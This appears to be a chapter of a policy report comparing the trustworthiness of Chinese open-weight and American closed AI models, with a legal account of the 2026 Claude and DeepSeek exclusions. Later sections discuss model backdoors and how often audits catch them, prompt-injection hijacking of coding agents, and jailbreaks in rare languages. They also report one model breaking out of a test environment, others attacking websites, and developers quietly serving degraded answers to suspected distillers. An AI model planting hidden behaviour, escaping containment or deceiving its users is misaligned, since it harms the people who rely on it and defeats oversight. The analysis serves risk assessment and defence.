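An American court can order that company to keep its records and hand them over, as happened to OpenAI in the New York Times case, and can require its staff to testify under oath. Europe's new product rules go further for injured individuals, because a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It would be hard to question Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou without Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing would have a strong reason to refuse if it had ordered the backdoor.

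## How US law excluded a domestic closed model and a foreign open one in 2026

In 2026 the United States used the same procurement law to exclude both Anthropic's Claude, a domestic closed model, and DeepSeek's foreign open-weight models, although nobody had publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in either. An adopter that sues over a planted backdoor has to prove who planted it, and sometimes why, but a government can refuse to buy a model on much less evidence.

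### What counts as a supply-chain risk

The law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 Department of Homeland Security order for federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Under the Act, a supply-chain risk exists when "any person" could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation or the information that passes through it.

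The words "any person" include Americans. Most of the verbs describe hostile acts, but people can manipulate something openly and for decent reasons, and the Anthropic case depended on the word "manipulate".

The government can use the Act in two ways. The head of an agency can exclude a supplier from the agency's own purchases of sensitive technology, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Or the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body drawn from several agencies, can recommend an order that covers many agencies, as it did with DeepSeek. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that the council sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, and each may accept, change or ignore it. The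 supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation, and 60 days after an order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The first published order under the council's procedure came in September 2025, when the intelligence agencies excluded Acronis, a Swiss security company.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

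Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

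On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon, however, would keep using Claude for up to six months.

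The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic (2026) challenged the one under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, and the one under section 3252, an older and narrower military procurement law, before a federal judge in California.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be running a black box, controlled by a hostile company, that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

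Anthropic replied that once it hands Claude over to the Pentagon or a contractor for use on a military system, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what anybody asks it. The deployed model doesn't change by itself. An update means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before putting it into service.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in updates, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version.

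The later argument is stronger, and it applies equally to open weights. Claude on a closed military network is much like a downloaded copy of Qwen. Both are fixed files that their makers can't reach, so the remaining risk is what the makers trained into them. The California judge, Rita Lin, observed that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden biases. One reason, from research on backdoors, is that ordinary testing rarely finds a trigger the tester doesn't know. But this is true of every AI supplier's models, so it couldn't justify excluding Anthropic alone. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model.

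### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She noted that many suppliers of military software could slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and publicly defended its refusal, after which officials said they could no longer trust it.

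Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Government agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with the company.

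The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from somebody else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation, within the meaning of the 2018 Act, by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to National Law Review, the majority thought that "manipulate" can describe an act done without bad intent, and that the Act covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. The judges accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but the 2018 Act, unlike section 3252, doesn't require an "adversary".

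According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

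Lin's earlier account was different. She had described the restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude as existing only in the contract, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them. The refusals in her record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If Katsas had those refusals in mind, they are weak evidence that the military's version would have failed in combat. They show that Anthropic can train limits into a model, which nobody disputes.

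The majority also let the Pentagon drop Claude entirely instead of reviewing it system by system. The majority doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic more than a cancelled contract would have, since the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the catch-all phrase "or otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. In her view, Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, but the majority's reading would make a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction give it up or risk becoming "a national security threat".

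Her worry that the ruling is too broad seems justified. Lawyers writing in National Law Review think it could cover any developer that can send out updates, and a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, because that company could "deny" the government the product. On that reading, the power to change a product is enough, even if nobody misuses that power. All the big AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so they all meet the majority's definition as soon as the government objects to a refusal.

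The government's best argument is about the military's dependence on its suppliers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* quotes Joel Thayer, a fellow there, as saying a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never denied that the Pentagon could make that choice. It is a weaker reason for making other companies remove Claude from their defence work, although a subcontractor's model can fail an army as badly as one the army bought itself.

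### What is still in force

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which remained open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's permanent injunction against the section 3252 designation is still in force. But the designation under the 2018 Act is also in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

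Contractors can't easily tell how far that goes. The standard clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether that covers a company-wide personnel or accounting program that includes Claude. Some contractors may drop Claude altogether to be safe. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June under export controls, which was unrelated to either designation.

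### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 is dated 24 July 2026 and took effect that day, but the public first saw it on 20 October, when the department published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CyberScoop dates the letter from the secretary, Markwayne Mullin, to 26 June, but the other accounts date it to July.

The law firm Wiley quotes the order in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Civilian agencies must exclude "DeepSeek, DeepSeek-affiliated entities, and their products" from their purchases. They must also remove those products, and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", from their systems. Contractors must check whether they have supplied or used any of this in government work and report what they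 find within three business days.

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither order gives reasons, and that the civilian order is broader because it also covers products built with DeepSeek's models.

Private companies may still use DeepSeek. The administration had also delayed a harsher measure, a trade blacklist, according to Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms for the blacklist in 2025, but officials held off publishing the names to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The report appeared in June, a few weeks before the date on the order.

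Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. The agencies presumably had the order by then, but a software company that had sold one of them a product built on DeepSeek's weights may not have known about it.

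### Whether the reasons reach an offline copy

International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and MeriTalk report Homeland Security's reasons, which mostly concern the service DeepSeek runs. The last column below shows how each reason applies to an agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own offline machine.

| Homeland Security's reason | What it concerns | Does it apply to an offline copy? |
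|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide access to companies' systems | Hosted service | No |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal details, and it may track users' devices | Hosted service | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive information to China | Hosted service | No |
| Researchers found critical flaws in the iPhone app | App | No |
| The models may contain malware or other security flaws | Model | Yes |
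| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Model | Yes |

The evidence for the malware concern was research on the iPhone app, which is a separate program from the weights. Flaws in the app reveal little about the files an agency would download, and a scanner can check those files for malware. The government had better evidence from the Commerce Department's CAISI, which had found DeepSeek's agents far easier to hijack than American ones. CrowdStrike had also found that R1 refused requests and wrote worse code on subjects that Beijing censors. Both findings concern the model itself, so they hold wherever it runs.

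Mullin's letter contains some of the confusion. According to CyberScoop, he wrote that DeepSeek's models store data on servers in China, but model weights don't store users' prompts. CyberScoop also notes that several of his concerns could apply to American models, since any hosted model receives what its users type.

The order therefore covers more than most of its reasons justify. A blanket rule does save agencies from having to find out where each supplier runs its model, or notice when a supplier switches from its own servers to DeepSeek's cheaper API. Agencies can also apply for exceptions by explaining why they need the product and how they would reduce the risk, and they could offer to run the model offline. But they need a compelling reason, such as a critical function they could not otherwise perform, so removing the data risk may not be enough.

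It is also unclear what counts as a "DeepSeek implementation". Rakuten's model, which is built on DeepSeek V3, would presumably count. A model that another company trained partly on R1's answers might not, although it could have inherited R1's biases. The order does not cover Kimi or Qwen, although their developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, are subject to the same Chinese intelligence law as DeepSeek.

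*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. China's foreign ministry responded to that earlier round of bans by saying that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. That doesn't meet the objection, because China's intelligence law makes it legal for the state to demand a company's help. Neither the objection nor the reply has much to do with weights that run on a machine DeepSeek doesn't control.

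### The Huawei precedent

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor want the government to act before Chinese models become as common as Chinese network equipment did. In the foreword to their November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China recall that another House committee warned in 2012 about Huawei and ZTE, the big Chinese network equipment makers. Small rural phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen describe the same pattern with drones from the Chinese company DJI. They think AI will be harder to deal with because a model, unlike a radio on a tower, can appear inside other products under another name.

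The comparison is strongest on that last point. Cursor's customers didn't know their model was built on Kimi, and a government that wanted to remove Chinese models wouldn't know which products used them.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the time needed for replacement. The chairmen themselves speak of months of work to replace a model, which fits DoorDash's estimate, while the phone networks needed years. Huawei's equipment was also worrying because phone companies relied on Huawei for software updates, which gave it a regular way into their networks. Alibaba has no way into a copy of Qwen that Airbnb runs on an American host. The chairmen say a model brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", meaning their priorities and assumptions. The D.C. Circuit had objected to much the same thing in Claude.

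Several of the committees' other complaints don't bear on whether an adopter can trust a model. The committees accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models. If that is true, American developers have been wronged, but the copies aren't necessarily unsafe to use. The committees also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Attackers can download such models regardless of which models American companies use. The committees may have stronger evidence that they can't publish, since they received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex.

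Their recommendations come under five headings:

- build an American alternative;
- know which models are running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on developers that copy American models without permission;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

Identifying the models in use would help adopters whatever they think of China, because nobody can check an unidentified model for known faults. An American alternative would also help, but only if it is good and cheap enough for companies like Airbnb to choose it. The committees found that no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese ones at the price companies want to pay.

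### What each decision distrusted

The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's control over Claude as the danger, and the same reasoning would apply to DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Under that reading, R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong is a supply-chain risk, because DeepSeek trained the model in a way that stops it from doing lawful work. This argument would have applied even to an offline copy of DeepSeek's weights, while the arguments about servers and accounts do not.

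Homeland Security's case rests mainly on DeepSeek's nationality and the location of its servers. Other governments could apply the same reasoning to American companies. If a Portuguese ministry excluded every hosted service whose home government can demand its data, it would have to exclude Claude and GPT-6 as well as DeepSeek's app, because the CLOUD Act and section 702 give the US government that power. The rule would still allow the ministry to run open-weight models on its own servers, including Chinese ones.

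The models' behaviour played a small part in both cases. In the Anthropic case, the only behaviour at issue was some refusals, which the company had told everyone to expect. Homeland Security mentioned biased and harmful content but relied mainly on other grounds. Neither exclusion was based on an inspection that had found something hidden, so a private company can learn little from them about which model is safer to use, but more about which one it may have to stop using. The two sets of orders forbid defence contractors to use Claude or DeepSeek in Pentagon work. They don't forbid Qwen, though other rules might.

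## Which is safer, for whom and for what

An American company that does no government work may use either Qwen or Claude, so it has to decide for itself which to trust with a given job. The advice it gets usually rests on one of three arguments: that open weights are safer because the adopter controls them, that a domestic closed model is safer because its maker has something to lose, or that nobody can tell which is safer, so the adopter should buy whatever works best for the money.

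### Inspecting, freezing and isolating the weights

The argument for open weights is that an adopter needs to trust the developer less, because it can inspect the model files, keep the version it inspected, and run that version on a machine with no outside connection. An ordinary API customer can do none of this.

The weakest premise is that adopters can find hidden problems by inspecting a model. White-box tools caught some of the backdoors that researchers planted and missed others, and few adopters will use such tools. Zingg and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that publishing the weights and data does not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. Detectors often fail when a poisoned model misbehaves without a trigger such as a particular phrase. Inspectors can also overlook problems outside the weights. Fedasiuk describes a flaw that Pillar Security disclosed in July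 2025. It let attackers hide instructions in a common type of model file, where most users and security tools would not see them. The flaw affected about 1.5 million files, and Hugging Face declined to class it as a security problem.

An adopter can freeze a model it has already downloaded, but later versions may not be available to download. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that it might withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area, such as cybercrime or biological weapons, unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety.

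Isolation is the best part of the argument because it protects against behavior nobody has detected. If a model has a hidden tendency to send customer records to Hangzhou, running it on a machine with no network connection prevents that.

The main objection to isolation is that it controls where the data goes but not what the model writes. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* grants that a model on American hardware sends nothing to China and that Beijing can't manipulate it through an API, but argues that this is not enough. A local copy still repeats the Chinese Communist Party's positions, including on subjects other than China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. Code that the model writes also leaves the isolated system when the company ships it, and a start-up's code may end up with a defence contractor.

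For some jobs, an adopter can check what a model writes more easily than the model itself. A clerk can compare a summary with the original email in a minute, but has no equally simple way to check 10,000 lines of code. Isolating the model also doesn't control who writes its input. A customer-service model reads messages from the public, so a stranger who knew a trigger could put it in a complaint. The argument for relying on output checks is therefore good for jobs where somebody can check the answer easily and no other program acts on it, but it gets weaker as answers become longer, more specialised or more widely passed on.

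### A maker with more to lose

The argument for the domestic closed model is about motives. Its developer would lose customers and contracts, and might be successfully sued, if somebody caught it planting hidden behaviour, so it is less likely to try. A Chinese developer has less to lose in America, and its government can order it to help the intelligence services. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the contrast most strongly, holding that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system behind it, a party-state that tolerates no independent centres of power. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands and took it to court, whereas it is hard to imagine Moonshot, a Chinese developer, doing the same to the Chinese military.

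But fear of punishment only deters people who expect to be caught, and a closed model's customers are badly placed to catch them. A domestic government may also want some hidden behaviour. In September 2026 three US security agencies advised American AI companies on how to stop Chinese competitors from distilling their models (training a new model on an existing model's answers). According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggested that companies vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of the model's reasoning, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. In confirmed cases companies can alter the answers, again without notice.

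The agencies' list of warning signs includes use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and co-ordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. A small American firm that runs coding agents all night on a shared pool of subscriptions would show all of these signs, and could get worse answers than it paid for without ever learning why.

A defender of closed models can reply that the agencies published this advice, that it tells companies to keep giving suspected distillers correct information, and that a mistaken downgrade gives the firm somewhat worse output without endangering its systems. American developers also have staff who talk to reporters and rivals who test their products, and courts can order them to hand over records. They publish more about their own testing. The Bulgarian article cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published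 safety-test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the 857 are presumably minor variants, and a missing test report isn't evidence of a backdoor, but it leaves the adopter with less information for judging the model.

The argument gives an American adopter a reason to think the company is less likely to plant a backdoor deliberately. It gives much less reassurance about a rogue employee or poisoned web text, because the company's leaders may not know about either. It also mostly doesn't apply outside the United States, since an adopter in Lisbon, for example, has little influence over either developer.

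### Equal lack of proof and equal probability

The argument for ignoring the question of trust is short:

1. No test can show that either model is free of hidden behaviour.
2. So the adopter has no reason to trust one more than the other.
3. So it should choose whichever does the job better for the price.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", a remark that Just Security quotes. The argument is appealing because the savings can be large. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and the two had the same score on a widely used performance index.

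The first step is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. No doctor can prove that a 25-year-old or a 75-year-old won't have a heart attack this year, but the 75-year-old is much more likely to have one. Similarly, an adopter can lack proof that either model is safe and still have good reason to think one is riskier.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of foreign open-weight models carry a backdoor, and that an audit using the weights catches 40 percent of those and never flags a clean model. Out of 10,000 foreign models, 100 have a backdoor, and the audit catches 40 of them. Of the 9,960 models that pass, 60 have a backdoor, or about 0.60 percent.

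Now suppose that 0.3 percent of domestic closed models carry a backdoor and that black-box tests catch 10 percent of those. Out of 10,000 domestic models, 30 have a backdoor and the tests catch 3, which leaves 27 among the 9,997 that pass, or about 0.27 percent. Neither model is proven clean, and the foreign one is still more than twice as likely to have a backdoor, even though its test was four times as likely to catch one.

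Unlike the doctor, the adopter has no statistics. With no confirmed case to count, an estimate of 1 percent for China and 0.3 percent for America may reflect only prejudice. The adopter can still learn something from such estimates by changing them and seeing whether its decision changes.

### Which numbers decide the answer

The table below changes only the starting probabilities, which are invented. The audit still catches 40 percent of backdoors in foreign models, and the black-box tests still catch 10 percent in domestic ones.

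| Foreign model, before testing | Domestic model, before testing | Foreign model, after a clean audit | Domestic model, after a clean test | Less likely to have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.60% | 0.27% | Domestic |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.06% | 0.27% | Domestic |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.24% | 0.27% | Foreign, barely |
| 1% | 1% | 0.60% | 0.90% | Foreign |

A better audit makes the foreign model the safer choice only when the two models' starting chances of having a backdoor are fairly close. With these catch rates, the foreign model is safer if the domestic starting chance is more than about two-thirds of the foreign one. The audit would need to catch 73 percent of backdoors to make the two equally safe in the first row, and 95 percent in the second. Microsoft's scanner caught 88 percent of planted fixed-response backdoors. At that rate, the foreign model's chance in the first row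 would drop to about 0.12 percent, well below the domestic model's, though a developer that knew about the scanner could plant a different kind of backdoor.

If the audit also flagged one clean model in ten, only about 4 percent of the flagged foreign models in the first row would have a backdoor, so the adopter would reject about 25 clean models for every backdoored one.

The adopter also has to consider what a backdoor would cost. In the first row, the two models differ by a third of a percentage point. A company that uses a billion tokens a month would save about $43,000 a year with the foreign model at January 2026 prices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the worst a backdoor could do is spoil some customer summaries, at a cost of $50,000. The foreign model's extra risk then adds about $166 in expected losses, far less than the savings. If the model instead runs an agent that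 could expose the company's source code and passwords, at a cost of $20 million, the extra risk adds about $66,000, and the domestic model is the better buy. The savings equal the added expected loss when a backdoor would cost about $13 million.

That calculation assumes that whoever controls a backdoor will certainly use it on this company within the year. If the chance is one in ten, the break-even loss rises to $130 million. A hostile government probably wouldn't make a holiday-rental company a priority, but it might target a company that makes submarine parts. The calculation also compares API prices, so a company that runs the model itself has to replace the foreign price with the cost of its own machines and staff. Expected cost is a poor guide to losses that an organisation couldn't survive, and an army or a power-grid operator would reasonably pay far more than that to avoid one.

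Choosing on price and performance makes sense when mistakes would do little harm, but not as a general rule. Which model is safer depends mostly on how much more likely one is than the other to contain a backdoor, before any inspection, and on how much harm a backdoor could do in that particular job. How well the adopter can inspect the model usually matters less than either.

### Four views on what governments should do

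The people who argue about Chinese models in Washington mostly disagree about these inputs, and their proposals follow from which one they emphasise.

Some want to improve the testing and apply it to every model. In Just Security, an author who has also written on the subject for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposes standards covering resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks, backdoors, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Any model that passed would count as safe, whether open or closed, American or foreign. The author expects no Chinese model to come close to passing, and wants the Commerce Department to use the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict. Fedasiuk similarly proposes minimum safety scores for any model that American cloud companies distribute. CNAS describes the threat in harsher terms than either, but its six recommendations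 are about testing, publishing results and sharing them with allies.

A standard could help substantially against hijacking and jailbreaks, because they are easy to measure. It would do little against backdoors, because a test can only measure the ones it finds. A standard for ideological alignment would be awkward to promote abroad, since a government such as Brazil's might want to score American models too.

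The chairmen of the two House committees emphasise the size of the loss and how hard a mistake is to undo. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want the government to bar all Chinese models, not only DeepSeek's, from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Private companies could still use them elsewhere, although the report cautions them against it, as Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

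The committees also worry about dependence, a separate risk from backdoors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees' case is strongest for sensitive systems, where the possible loss is so large that even a small difference in its probability matters. It is weaker for contract work in general, which includes many jobs where a bad answer would do little harm.

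Others defend access to Chinese models and emphasise the drawbacks of a ban. Sherman points to Hugging Face, which needed a Chinese model to investigate an attack. Brookings compares a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home and left other markets to Chinese makers. It also argues that open models are easier to evaluate because anyone can scrutinise them, but the audits so far give that only modest support. More than 20 companies, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Some sell the chips and cloud services those models run on, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't refute it.

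James Landay of Stanford thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong kind of openness. He told Stanford HAI that open weights are enough to answer "Can I run this?" but that he needs open source to tell whether he can trust a model. By open source he means releasing the code, the weights, and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. If developers did that, he says, the country a model came from would matter less. The best reply to him comes from Zingg and colleagues, who found that users of even a fully open model still have to trust its developer. They do not recommend one level of openness for everyone. Landay's proposal would still give inspectors more to examine and let them study where a model's assumptions came from, which nobody can do with Qwen.

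The Trump administration is considering a disclosure rule that is lighter than any of these. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, companies such as Airbnb would have to post on their websites that they use Chinese models. Fedasiuk also favours disclosure, mainly of where a company processes its users' data, though he admits that it will "catch the negligent, not the indifferent". Just Security objects that a label means nothing unless the public can also see how the model did in tests. A label would let customers avoid models they had already decided against, which Cursor's customers couldn't do.

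### An American company that summarises messages offline

Suppose a furniture retailer in Ohio receives 5,000 customer messages a day and wants a two-line summary of each for its support staff. It can run a model on its own server with no internet connection.

Most of what people fear from Chinese models doesn't apply here. The messages stay on site, they concern sofas and not politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan, and the summaries are short enough for staff to check against the originals. If a stranger knew a hidden trigger and put it in a complaint, the result would be a bad summary. Using a closed American model would create a small but certain exposure, because customers' names, addresses and complaints would go to another company, which may keep them for 30 days.

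The retailer is therefore probably safer with open weights on its own machine, whoever made them. It should still try an American open-weight model first, on a few thousand of its old messages. Ordinary summarising doesn't need the best model, and an American one would spare the retailer a disclosure rule, a future ban or awkward questions from customers. If only Qwen is good enough, it is a reasonable choice. Uren reports that DoorDash treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on several overlapping safeguards. The retailer could do the same on a smaller scale. It should keep the original message beside each summary and have someone compare a sample every week.

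The answer changes if the summaries start to trigger actions. Suppose the retailer lets the model approve refunds under $200. Anyone who could make the model misread a complaint could then collect money, even if the model has no backdoor, because a sentence such as "the manager has already approved this" might be enough. The retailer then needs a fixed rule outside the model, such as a limit of one automatic refund per customer per year.

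Renting a server for the same weights makes a smaller difference, but the host may not have checked the model. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves their safety evaluation to the customer. These include the Chinese open-weight models, Just Security reports. The licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A retailer that rents K3 from a big American host may therefore depend on a contract between the host and Moonshot that it has never seen.

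### A European ministry to which both are foreign

The argument that a domestic maker has more to lose gives a ministry in Lisbon little reason to prefer either OpenAI or Alibaba, since both are foreign companies whose governments can make demands of them. The ministry might think Washington less likely than Beijing to plant something in a model that Portugal uses, because Portugal and the United States are allies, or it might discount the alliance because allies spy on each other. If it assumes that both governments are equally likely to plant something, as in the last row of the table, the model it can audit is the safer choice, provided somebody competent does the audit. The ministry could arrange that through its national cybersecurity agency.

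The ministry has a better reason to prefer weights it holds itself: neither the US nor the Chinese government can then demand its documents from a host or cut off the model. Zingg and colleagues divide digital sovereignty into control over the systems a country already uses and the ability to build or buy new ones without depending on one supplier. A downloaded model gives the ministry most of that control but very little of that ability, so it will need a source of better models in two years.

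The ministry could use European open weights instead of Chinese ones. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of Mistral Large 3. Among fully open models, Zingg and colleagues list Apertus 1.5 from Switzerland and Lucie-7B from France. These may be less capable than Kimi K3 or GPT-6, so the ministry has to find out whether they are good enough for translating forms or searching its archives. As with Rakuten's model, a model presented as national may be built on a foreign one. Bulgaria's BgGPT, for example, is Google's Gemma 2 with more training.

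A ministry's choice depends more on the subject of its work than the retailer's did. An agriculture ministry that sorts subsidy applications could use Qwen on its own servers without much worry. A foreign ministry that drafts briefings on the Baltic or the South China Sea should not rely on a model that learned the Chinese Communist Party's version of events, even if the model runs on isolated servers, and it should check American models just as carefully for American assumptions. Both ministries should test models in their own language. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that attackers get past a model's safeguards more often in languages that were rare in its training data, because the model can interpret the request but doesn't classify it as harmful. A model that passed an English safety test could do worse in Portuguese and much worse in Estonian.

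A closed model on the ministry's own premises would keep the documents in-house and perform better. But the developer could decline to renew the licence or supply a new version, perhaps on its government's orders. A ministry could sensibly use a hosted closed model for work that is already public, such as drafting press releases, and keep a downloaded model ready as a fallback. It should avoid building a service for citizens on a single foreign API.

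### A software firm whose coding agent has network access

A firm with 40 programmers wants an agent that reads its code, installs packages, looks things up on the web and proposes changes. The agent needs a network connection, so the firm loses the best argument for open weights, which is that the model can run offline. It can still freeze the model, but that doesn't help much if text on a web page can change what the agent does.

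Hijacking is a much more likely problem for this firm than a backdoor. The rates in this example are invented, but they keep the twelvefold gap CAISI measured between DeepSeek's agents and American ones. If an American agent follows 1 hostile instruction in 100, a DeepSeek agent follows 12 in 100, and each encounters ten such instructions in a year, the chance of at least one successful hijacking that year is about 10 percent for the American agent and 72 percent for the DeepSeek one. Both are far higher than the 0.60 percent chance of a backdoor, so the firm should put more effort into preventing hijacking.

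The gap may be narrower with newer models, since GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's tests. American models are not safe to leave unsupervised either. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute but did not go on to attack other companies' websites, unlike American models, which had done so in the summer.

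For this firm, a domestic closed model is probably the safer choice in late 2026, mostly because closed models have resisted hijacking better in tests and only slightly because of the developer's nationality. The firm should check the latest test results and switch if an open-weight model overtakes the closed ones. Whichever model it picks, it can limit the damage by restricting the agent to a short list of websites, giving it passwords that expire within hours, and requiring a person's approval before the agent puts code into the product. These limits are somewhat inconvenient, but they help protect the firm from both backdoors and hijacking.

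If the firm's agents work through the night on pooled subscriptions, the developer could also mistake them for distillers and quietly route them to a weaker model. A single business account in the firm's name would reduce that risk, and running the same 50 test tasks every week would show whether quality had dropped.

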